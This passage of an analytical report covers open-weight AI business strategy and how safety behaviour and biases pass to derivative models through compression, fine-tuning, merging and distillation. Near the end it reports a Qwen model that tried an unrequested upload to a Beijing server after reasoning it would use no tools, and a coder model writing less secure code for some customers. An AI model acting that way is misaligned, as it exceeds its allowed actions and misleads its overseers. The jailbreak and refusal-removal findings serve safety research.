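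The developer and the specialist can't reach the better outcome by themselves, because the developer chooses its openness after they have divided the revenue. Once it had secured such a large share, it could earn 0.099 by closing the model, so the specialist wouldn't believe a promise to keep it open. A penalty of about 0.03 is enough to make that promise believable. For a strong model with a performance of 1, a modest penalty would cost the developer money without making it open anything. The penalty would have to be about 0.88, and the developer would earn only 0.11 by complying, compared with 0.49 without regulation.

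These results assume that a fully open model earns its developer only a reputation. Alibaba can also sell cloud services, and Nvidia can sell chips, so they need less persuasion to release open models. Contrary to the general prediction, Moonshot published the weights of its flagship when it was short of computing power and could hope to charge companies that hosted the model. Such fees may bring extra legal duties in Europe. Qiu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not if the developer makes money from them.

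### Meta and Alibaba close their leading models

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2023 that AI companies might be "open first, closed later", attracting users with free models and then locking them in. Blackburn's theory of early tolerance and later tightening describes the same pattern. Meta and Alibaba have since given away leading models and then kept newer ones closed.

| Model | Date | Weights | Terms |
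|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama models | 2023–2025 | Available | Meta's own licence |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Meta's apps and paid service |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Available | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Available | Restrictive licence |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed | Meta's own services |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Available | Restrictive licence |
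| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed | Alibaba's own services |

Meta's timing doesn't fit the theory that it planned to profit from captive users, because a developer with that plan would have tightened its terms while it still led. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, after its share of new derivatives had fallen to a quarter of its peak. It looks more like Meta was abandoning a strategy that had stopped working.

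*What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, a commentary, says that other developers' open models absorbed Meta's departure without disruption. Little evidence shows whether Llama's users followed Meta to Muse Spark. Meta put the model into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where billions of people could use it without choosing it, so its popularity there would not be evidence of what the programmers who had built on Llama did. Those programmers could keep their old weights or download another developer's, but they could not work the same way with a closed model.

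Within four months, Meta was releasing weights again. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) described Muse Glimmer as small enough to run on a PC with one consumer graphics card. Muse Spark Open, which followed in October, has 816 billion weights. Meta did not go back to its old policy, although *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) called the release a reversal. Lambert believes Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and Meta had already released version 1.3. A few days earlier, it had also introduced the much stronger Muse Wonder without releasing the weights. Meta now gives away an older model and sells access to its best one, much as NovelAI did with its first image model.

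Meta's new licence also requires far more companies to negotiate than Llama's did. According to Lambert, any company that uses Muse Spark Open in a product and has revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta. That covers many ordinary businesses, and Meta could charge them. The licence also requires products to display "Built with Muse" and extends its conditions to derivatives and the model's outputs.

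Lambert expects many people to ignore these terms and Meta to pursue only the worst breaches. If so, this licence is also loose in practice, and its benefits are just as uncertain. Lambert calls the terms an unnecessary risk for a developer trying to win users back.

Alibaba may have been returning to its usual practice when it launched Qwen4-Max without open weights. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, says that Qwen3.8-Max was the first model in the Max line with open weights, which would make that release the exception. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, instead contrasted the closed model with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba still plans to release the weights of smaller Qwen4 models, which are the kind most people build on.

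Alibaba also cut its prices, whereas a seller with captive customers would be expected to raise them. According to the Korean post, Qwen4-Max costs 25% less than its predecessor for new input and 70% less for input the system has already stored. On Alibaba's own test of office work, the cost per task fell from $4.43 to $1.67.

Alibaba had little room to charge more. Qwen4-Max came first in only four of the 16 tests that Alibaba published, and models including Kimi K3.1 beat it in others. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) dates the model's general release to 16 November, so it is too early to know whether users of the open version will switch to it.

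### American models built on Chinese weights

American companies that adapted large Chinese models in early 2026 got weights worth a great deal of money for free. The Chinese developers had paid for training, and the American companies only had to adapt the models. They can keep the files permanently, even if the original developer doesn't release the weights of its next model or goes out of business.

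American hosts and consultancies gain in the same way. IBM added two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 to its business platform in February 2025, 字母榜 reported. In August 2026, IBM signed a $240 million agreement with Together AI, whose catalogue includes DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax models, to build computing clusters on IBM's cloud.

Users of Chinese open-weight models depend on future releases and on permission to use them. Developers can restrict either one, as Moonshot did with its stricter terms for K3 and Alibaba did by keeping Qwen4-Max closed. The American government could also cut off access. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist. Officials also considered restricting Chinese open-weight models more broadly, but Mozilla reports that the government decided against a ban.

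A company can reduce this risk by keeping its data and tests ready for another base model, if a good one exists. Without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's new model, the best Western open-weight model in October would have trailed more than 20 Chinese ones, by Lambert's count. In Raschka's figures for December, Ergo is 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American company that had to give up Chinese models would therefore lose about three months of progress and have to pay to switch. That would be a nuisance for most businesses but could be serious for one that sells the most capable open model it can find.

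American developers also gain if customers prefer a domestic supplier. Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. Many companies may have built on Chinese weights because no Western developer offered a good alternative. If so, they would switch quickly once one did.

### Whether openness weakens or strengthens large firms

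Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft led a group of companies urging American policymakers to support open-weight models. Their letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own. It also says that open weights increase competition in chips, cloud services and applications, and keep customers from depending on one provider. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

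Many of the signatories would gain commercially. Nvidia sells the chips, and Microsoft hosts both open and closed models. OpenAI's support is more surprising, since it earns most of its money from closed models. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had written days earlier that a world dominated by open-weight models could become a "dystopian hellscape", as Krywko reported. Despite these interests, the letter's claim about entry is well supported for companies that adapt or host models. K3 alone gave more than ten hosts a model to sell within weeks.

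The claim is much weaker for companies that want to train a leading model. These companies still have to pay for the necessary chips, and free weights make it harder to recover the cost. The letter's signatories ask the government to expand access to computing power, which suggests that they don't think open weights are enough.

Widder, West and Whittaker are among the best-known critics of the idea that openness spreads power. Foster says they accuse large firms of "open washing", which means making themselves look public-spirited while drawing on shared software and data and strengthening their hold on the industry. The market for computing power supports this view, because most companies that download a large model must rent machines to run it, often from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. If Moonshot gets the 30% it wants from those three, they will still collect the other 70%, but must pay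 for the chips and electricity.

The critics' argument is weaker for model developers. Meta gave away Llama for years and lost most of its lead to Chinese companies that had borrowed Llama's design. Foster takes a middle position, in which leading firms open their models for strategic reasons but competition between them spreads some knowledge and opportunity to others. This view fits the record better than either extreme. Firms with chips or data centres can profit whichever model is popular, while a developer with only a model must keep improving it.

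Competition authorities have reasons to take both sides seriously. Federal Trade Commission staff warned in 2023 about firms that start out open and close later, but wrote in 2024 that open-weight models could lower costs and give customers more choice. Xu and colleagues note that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority emphasises switching costs and whether different companies' products work together. They also cite a 2025 Federal Trade Commission study of AI partnerships, which found that the partnerships varied widely in how they divided revenue and control and in whether they were exclusive.

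The same questions apply to agreements between open-weight developers and cloud companies. A revenue share leaves customers free to choose another host, although it may raise the price. If Moonshot promised to license K3 to only one large cloud company, customers would lose much of that choice, even though anyone could still download the weights.

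## How safety behaviour passes from a model to its derivatives

A company that builds on another developer's weights also gets the behaviour that developer trained into them, including some it may not want. The model may refuse to help with a crime, which most companies would welcome, but also avoid questions about Tiananmen Square. If such behaviour survives adaptation, a developer whose model has many derivatives spreads its safety defaults along with its weights. How much survives depends largely on how people adapt the model.

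### Exact and compressed copies

An exact copy keeps the original's refusals if people run it with the same software and settings. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, regenerated 100 answers from the same weights for each of two small models, and the text was identical every time. The copy does not include any filters that run on the developer's own servers.

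The effects of compression are less predictable. Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights and found no clear change in refusals at 8 bits per weight. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get past a model's refusals), down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests with similar wording, so compression hadn't made it better at recognising harm. In a separate stress test, an AI judge rated 24.2% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers harmful, up from 18.0%. Based on human labels, the rise was about 19 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test.

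To find the cause, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors that compression introduces. The shuffled errors were as large as the real ones but had almost no effect on average. Scaling the real errors changed the effect roughly in proportion, and reversing their sign reversed it. The exact pattern of rounding therefore matters, and a user can infer little from the number of bits per weight about whether a copy will still refuse.

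Compressing a model can weaken its refusals without lowering its scores on ordinary quality tests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while answer quality held steady or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods of compressing weights to 4 bits.

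Q4_K_M, a 4-bit setting for GGUF files, did much better. It never changed the refusal rate by more than three points in Kadadekar's comparison, and it shifted neither of the two models Kaya tried it on. Many people who run models at home probably get most of the original refusals, but the volunteers who make these files would have to test each one to be sure.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on entirely harmless examples could weaken its refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in newer models. It covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, made with five harmless datasets. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table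 covers the 120 versions made with adapters.

| Original model | Harmful requests it complied with | After fine-tuning, where refusal weakened | After fine-tuning, where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% (9 versions) | 0–1% (6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% (9) | 1–4% (6) |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% (9) | 22–28% (6) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18–24% (4) | 2–15% (11) |
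| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 12–48% (10) | 0–8% (5) |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13–36% (7) | 1–11% (8) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11–22% (9) | 0–3% (6) |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% (9) | 0–1% (6) |

Training on collections of general instructions and answers usually weakened refusals, while training on medical questions or maths problems rarely did. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on school maths. Even repeated runs with the same model and data differed by as much as 26 points. A company therefore can't assume that its derivative is safe because someone else's similar one was.

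Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using the numbers at the end of the user's request, the probes separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

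The difference appeared slightly later, at the last token before the answer. There, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. The information that a request is harmful is still in the model, but it no longer leads to a refusal as reliably. Repair therefore looks more feasible than if training had erased the distinction, although a probe can't show what information the model uses.

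*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning methods such as adapters can preserve, weaken or improve safety, depending mostly on the method and the base model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) points out that small changes in how researchers generate answers can alter safety scores substantially, and that automated judges are unreliable when fine-tuning has left a model incoherent. Cao and colleagues reduced the problem with judges by counting incoherent answers separately and checking their results with two judges.

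### Making refusals last

One way to protect refusals is to teach safety during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Developers usually add safety training afterwards. SafeLM's developers instead rewrote unsafe pretraining documents as safer text, refusals and educational articles. The model, which has 1.7 billion weights, kept its refusals through later fine-tuning better than a similar model with ordinary safety training, but it did worse on general tests.

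Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used SafeLM as a teacher for other models. Each student wrote its own answers to safety prompts, and SafeLM's predictions were used to correct them token by token. When the researchers then fine-tuned a student of the same size on maths problems, the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers rose by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model with ordinary safety training. The student also scored 48% on general tests, compared with the teacher's 27%.

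The method also worked on larger Llama models, even though they use a different tokenizer. A safety behaviour can therefore spread between model families without anyone copying the weights, but only if someone wants it and pays for the extra training.

*HyperSafe* (2026) describes a way to repair safety behaviour in fine-tuned models that are already in use. Across 12 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, it cut the rate of harmful answers to about 0.1% or less on three tests. With Llama Guard 4, Meta's separate filter model, the rates were between 6.5% and 53.6%. The gap was widest on a test that had also supplied other examples for HyperSafe's training, so that comparison favours HyperSafe.

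These defences address accidental loss, which matters to a company that fine-tunes a model for another reason and wants to keep its refusals. Anyone who holds the weights can still remove safety training deliberately, as Kaya notes. A developer that publishes its weights can therefore give careful users a better default, but it can't make others keep it.

### Merged models

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested how merging affects safety skills. They trained one version of Gemma-3-1B to refuse jailbreak prompts and another to sort medical requests into four levels of harm, then merged the two in equal parts using four common methods.

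The merged models refused 81% to 85% of jailbreak prompts, nearly as many as the specialist's 88%. But they correctly rated the level of harm for at most 13% of medical requests, compared with 77% for the other specialist and about 25% expected from random guessing. The merged models also refused more harmless requests than the original Gemma did.

Refusal survived merging largely because learning to refuse had changed the weights four to five times as much as learning to grade harm. When Choudhary and colleagues gave both versions the same amount of training data, one merging method produced a model that lost most of its refusals and recovered a little of the ability to grade harm. The other three methods still favoured refusal. The test covered only one small model and one pair of skills, but it suggests that a merge can keep whichever behaviour changed the weights more, even if that behaviour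 is unwanted.

Merging can also dilute safety training. Choudhary and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which one unsafe model could compromise the safety of a merged model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging each of two chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its own version from before chat training. The merged models' scores for avoiding toxic text fell to about the level of the earlier versions, while their knowledge of hazardous subjects hardly changed.

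The paper's defence is that merging adds no new danger because the earlier version is already public. That is a fair point about determined misusers, who could download that version anyway, but it is less reassuring for someone who downloads a merged chat model and expects it to behave like the original.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation can pass on unwanted behaviour along with the skill a developer wants, or weaken good behaviour the student model already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distilling harmless tasks into student models made them better at those tasks but more likely to comply with harmful requests. All its experiments used adapters, so the increase in harmful compliance may be partly the same damage that other harmless fine-tuning causes.

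*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports more mixed results for student models after one round of distillation from a reasoning model. On ordinary prompts, the share of toxic answers rose only slightly, from 17.7% to 20.3%, while stereotyping rose from 4.9% to 10.5%. But in a test where examples showed the model how to protect personal information, leaks fell from 22.4% to 5.1%.

Errors may pass on more readily than correct answers. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that, where knowledge does transfer, student models pick up a disproportionate share of the teacher's mistakes. This finding is about neural networks in general, and a wrong classification is quite different from a political bias, so it would be a stretch to treat it as a rule about chatbots' values.

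### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, but ask it only to continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on these numbers may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

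Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model but not when they had different ones. In a simplified version of their mathematical explanation, both models start from the same weights, and the trait corresponds to a small change, d, in the teacher's weights. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output changes with each weight.

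When a student and teacher start from the same base model, one small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by a multiple of JᵀJd. Here d is the teacher's own weight change, and J is the matrix that converts small weight changes into output changes. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is proportional to dᵀJᵀJd, which is the squared length of Jd and so can't be negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's trait and usually moves it closer, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the models have different bases, their matrices also differ, and the overlap could be positive or negative.

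This argument covers one small training step and a trait stored in the weights. In many experiments the trait comes from an instruction, so the argument explains those results less directly. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the trait will become strong enough to notice, and students only sometimes acquire it.

Later work found more ways for traits to pass between models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, which a test for the original trait would miss. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student that learns from its own answers and a judge model's scores for them can acquire the judge's preference without seeing any of the judge's text. When the judge came from a different model than the student did, the experiments detected no transfer.

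*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA adapters. If that is right, full fine-tuning might avoid it, but many models would still be exposed because most of the Qwen derivatives listed on Hugging Face are adapters.

Subliminal learning matters most within a model family. A programmer who trains one Qwen derivative on another's answers could pass on a hidden trait even after removing every suspicious sentence from the data. If Moonshot did distil Anthropic's Fable 5 into Kimi K3, subliminal learning would probably not have worked, because the two companies' models presumably have different bases. Kimi could still have learned whatever was visible in the answers, as could SafeLM's students, which trained on prompts about safety.

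### Political restrictions in Chinese models

Chinese AI services must register with the government before they launch to the public. According to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, laboratories must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. These rules apply to public services in mainland China, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article on the anoni.net news site, found no provision specifically about publishing weights. But if a developer trains one model both to run a public service in China and to release openly, the published weights will still carry the restrictions.

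In *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026), Nous Research, a company that adapts open-weight models, tested models on 803 prompts it had written about subjects such as democracy and surveillance. An AI judge checked each answer for required facts and for any phrase that adopted the Chinese government's position as the model's own. It found such phrases in 22% of answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, 16% from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 15% from GLM 5.3. The rate for Western models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, was below 1%.

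Chinese models vary in how they answer politically sensitive questions. Ozerov (2026) reported in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* that GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and described the evidence. The language of the question also matters. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reported that the company Interpretic AI tested Qwen3.8-27B on 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese and found that it gave censored answers 87% of the time. Nous Research used different questions and a stricter definition, so the two figures aren't comparable.

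The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported similar behaviour in September 2025, finding that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested.

### Attempts to remove the restrictions

Companies have been trying to remove political restrictions from models since at least February 2025, when the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1. Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) announced a Qwen model without political refusals and said that its standard safety limits remained intact. If that is right, political refusals and safety refusals are at least partly separable.

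More recent attempts have reportedly brought large improvements. Interpretic AI reduced censored answers from 98 out of 113 to 4. Nous Research retrained Qwen3.8-27B on data from a teacher model called Inkling and cut the share of answers with official framing from 22% to 0.9%. The model's average score for stating the required facts also rose from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 5, still below Mistral Large 4's score of 3.7.

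All these companies tested their own products. Nous Research has published its questions and grading instructions, so others can check its result. Interpretic AI did not identify the model it used as a judge, and it warned that a full answer is not necessarily a correct one.

Removing one viewpoint also means training in another. Nous Research says it aims to reinforce Western values, and its test checks only for the Chinese government's position. A model could score perfectly and still have absorbed some other bias from Inkling.

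### Seventeen models built on Qwen

Political restrictions can also affect products that don't hold conversations. Many AI systems use a small *decision model* to judge whether to answer a request, run a search for it or block it. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, reported results for 17 decision models from eight suppliers, all built on Qwen. The work comes from Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models for customers.

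Hirundo wrote 496 pairs of similar requests, with one request in each pair about China and the other about somewhere else. It measured, on a scale of 0 to 100, how much more restrictive each model was towards the request about China, then applied a small adapter to reduce the gap.

| Qwen base | Models tested | Gap before the patch | Gap after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 | 1.3–11.0 | 0.4–2.2 |
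| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 11.6–18.1 | 3.0–3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5 | 11.4–20.4 | 2.1–6.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1 | 12.6 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | 10.1–23.1 | 4.5–9.7 |

Sixteen of the 17 models had a gap of at least 10 points. OpenAI's decision model had almost none, and Google's had a gap of 5.1. One of Perplexity's models had a gap of 16.0. Perplexity had removed Chinese political restrictions from DeepSeek-R1 the year before, so even a company that knows about the problem can apparently inherit it again from a new base model.

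The results support Leybovich's view that the bias came from Qwen, since it appeared in products from many suppliers and shrank when Hirundo modified the Qwen part of each model. But the bias varied a good deal among models with the same base. Among those built on Qwen3.8-27B, the largest gap was more than twice the smallest, and the two models built on the smallest base model scored 1.3 and 11.0. The suppliers' own training must have weakened the bias in some cases or strengthened it in others.

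Comparing Qwen derivatives with OpenAI's and Google's products can't separate the effect of the base model from everything else the companies did differently. Comparing a Qwen model and a Western one after the same decision training would be more informative. Hirundo also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a solution.

A bias can affect what a model does as well as what it permits. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes another Hirundo test, in which Qwen3-Coder wrote the same web service for different customers. Attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one.

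That test covered one model and one task, which Hirundo chose because it had shown the clearest gap in a smaller trial. Hirundo acknowledges it can't tell whether anyone intended the difference. After Hirundo modified the model, the main gaps were no longer significant, but *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports one remaining significant gap, between the American contractor and a neutral customer.

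### Political restrictions in Western models

Western models have political restrictions of their own. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested 10 widely used models, nearly all of them American. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked them to write criticism of governments and political leaders. Fortune reported in August 2026 that the models refused, on average, 34% of requests about five countries that restrict political speech, including China and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about five freer countries. The tests took place in Australia, where the first five countries' restrictions don't apply.

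The results varied widely between models, and Suzor said in *An Export We Don't Want* that the Board didn't know why. Training data may be responsible, or developers may have made their models cautious about defaming anyone. The Board tested developers' own models, so its results don't show whether models built on Llama or Gemma inherit the same reluctance. But they show that choosing an American base model wouldn't guarantee freedom from political restrictions, including Chinese ones.

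### A rare behaviour in a Qwen3.8 model

Some inherited behaviour may be too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published in October 2026, described a security test in which Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

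Cohere's isolated test system blocked an attempt by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 to upload a file to Beijing. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. The model completed the task correctly when Cohere ran it again. Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment.

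Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells models for companies to run on their own systems, so it gains if customers distrust Qwen. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports that other researchers soon suggested a less sinister explanation. Developers train AI agents on thousands of simulated tasks. If many of Alibaba's simulations stored files on Alibaba's cloud servers, the model could have learned to do the same elsewhere. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said Cohere's models had also developed odd habits in training.

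Critics also objected to how Cohere investigated the cause. Cohere gave the model the start of the suspicious command and counted how often the model completed it in a worrying way. This method can help explain a behaviour, but it greatly exaggerates how often the behaviour would occur in normal use.

The accidental explanation seems more likely, but an accident could still leak data. At a rate of one attempt per 100,000 calls, a service handling 10 million calls a week would see about 100 attempts a week. A company that tested the model with 1,000 calls would have only about a 1% chance of seeing one, and it would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance. Few companies that fine-tune a model are likely to test it that much. Blocking unnecessary network access would protect them with much less effort.

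### One flaw in many derivatives

Products that look unrelated can share a weakness if they are built on the same base model. Luria lists several American products built on Chinese models. The coding tool Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey both built models on Moonshot's Kimi, while Thomson Reuters built one on Qwen. A serious flaw in Kimi could therefore affect both Cursor and Harvey, and their customers might not realise this.

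Sharing a base makes failures more likely to happen together, though it doesn't necessarily make the average product less safe. Suppose that each base has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw and passes any flaw on to every derivative. If 1,000 companies use 1,000 different bases, about ten of them will probably have a flaw. If they all use the same base, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none of them has the flaw and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. A business could then switch suppliers after a failure and find the same problem in the new product.

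Real derivatives don't inherit every flaw so reliably, as the differences among Hirundo's 17 models show. A shared base also has advantages, because more people look for its faults and a repair for one derivative may work on others with little change. Hirundo's adapters reduced the bias in every model it patched and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

Repairs spread less easily than the original flaw because each supplier has to install them. Alibaba could correct the next Qwen model, but not the copies already in use. The original 17 decision models had about 1.2 million downloads in the month before Hirundo released its patches, and anyone who continues to use those files will be using a biased model.

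### Whether protective behaviour is easier to lose

Harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals in most of Cao and colleagues' models, while a bias about China survived in nearly all of Hirundo's. The studies used different models, training data and measures, so this contrast doesn't show that bad behaviour is more likely to persist than good behaviour. Protective behaviour also survived in the decision models, which still blocked harmful requests.

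Other evidence is just as mixed. In the merging experiment, the model kept its general tendency to refuse but lost a finer protective skill. Distillation increased stereotyping but improved privacy. How training affects a behaviour seems to depend on how much the behaviour changed the weights and how closely the new training data relate to it. None of these experiments suggests that it depends on whether people consider the behaviour good or bad.

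People's choices may still affect which behaviours persist. A developer that notices a drop in refusals can try to restore them, but it is unlikely to correct a bias it has never tested for. People who dislike safety refusals also have a reason to remove them, whereas slightly insecure code or a wrongly blocked request may go unnoticed.

A direct comparison would ask the same models both harmful and politically sensitive questions, before and after the same harmless training. Cao and colleagues have already tested harmful requests on 138 fine-tuned models, 69 of them based on Qwen3, and have published their code and lists of requests. Researchers could add politically sensitive questions to the tests of the Qwen3 models. If the models became equally willing to answer both kinds of question, political restrictions probably seemed durable because of which models people had tested and how.

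## How safety tools, documents and rules spread with a model

Apart from the refusals trained into a model's weights, most of a developer's safety measures are separate files or services. Someone who downloads Llama doesn't automatically get Meta's filter for harmful requests, and can ignore Meta's advice about the model's weaknesses. These measures can also spread without the weights, since a company that runs Qwen can use Meta's filter.

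### Guard models

A *guard model* is an AI model that checks what people ask a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. It labels each text safe or unsafe and usually names the hazard, such as hate or self-harm. The company running the chatbot can then block unsafe text.

Meta made the first Llama Guard in 2023 by fine-tuning Llama 2. It covered six kinds of hazard, according to *Defensive M2S* (2026), and later versions used a longer list from MLCommons, an industry association. MLCommons also has a safety test, AILuminate, which grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent. Staff of Meta, Google and Nvidia co-wrote the paper *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), so Meta helped write the standard that its free tool spreads.

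The list changed as it spread. AILuminate has 12 categories and Llama Guard 4 has 14, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. Llama Guard 4 gives elections a separate category and adds one for abuse of code interpreters, which run code a chatbot has written. AILuminate allows medical or legal advice that comes with a disclaimer, but Llama Guard 4's published definition makes no such exception. Two companies that follow MLCommons could therefore block different answers.

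Meta's chatbot filter, Llama Guard, is easy to obtain. Microsoft's catalogue of AI models includes *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, and a Mozilla.ai toolkit supports the series, according to its documentation page *Llama Guard*. Nvidia offers Llama Guard 4 and has built its own guard model on Llama 3.1. None of this shows how many chatbots run the filter.

Running a guard model takes extra memory and computing power, which gives people a reason not to use one. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights, so a hobbyist with a 3-billion-weight chatbot would need about four times as much memory for the guard as for the chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of the company's recent launches. Someone running a model at home has little reason to accept these demands, though a company may do so to protect its reputation.

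Even companies that use Llama Guard 4 get only partial protection. In Meta's own tests, it caught 69% of unsafe answers in English and 43% in seven other languages. It also wrongly flagged 11% of safe English answers.

Guard models are derivatives, and many newer ones have a Qwen base. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models. None of the seven from 2023 and 2024 used Qwen, but eight of the 11 from 2025 and 2026 did. Alibaba made six of those eight, so the change partly reflects its own output. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the American institute Ai2 made the other two, both called PolyGuard. They may have chosen Qwen for its quality, since the Qwen-based guards in the test generally detected unsafe content better than similarly sized guards with other bases.

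### Who writes the list of hazards

A guard model's list of hazards is a safety default. If Qwen-based tools replace American ones, Alibaba's view of what counts as harmful might replace Meta's. The table compares four published lists, including the one for Google's guard model, ShieldGemma.

| Subject | AILuminate | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 12 | 14 | 4 | 9 |
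| Hate | Own category | Own category | Own category | Part of "unethical acts" |
| Suicide and self-harm | Own category | Own category | No separate category | Own category |
| Child sexual exploitation | Own category | Own category | No separate category | No separate category |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | Own category | Own category | No separate category | No separate category |
| Copyright | Part of intellectual property | Part of intellectual property | No separate category | Own category |
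| Elections | Part of specialised advice | Own category | No separate category | No separate category |
| Politics in general | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category | Own category |
| Jailbreak attempts | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category | Own category |

Only Qwen3Guard has a general category for politics. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) limits it to deliberate, demonstrable falsehoods that concern government actions, historical events or public figures and could deceive the public or cause social harm. Read literally, this definition doesn't cover accurate criticism of the Chinese government.

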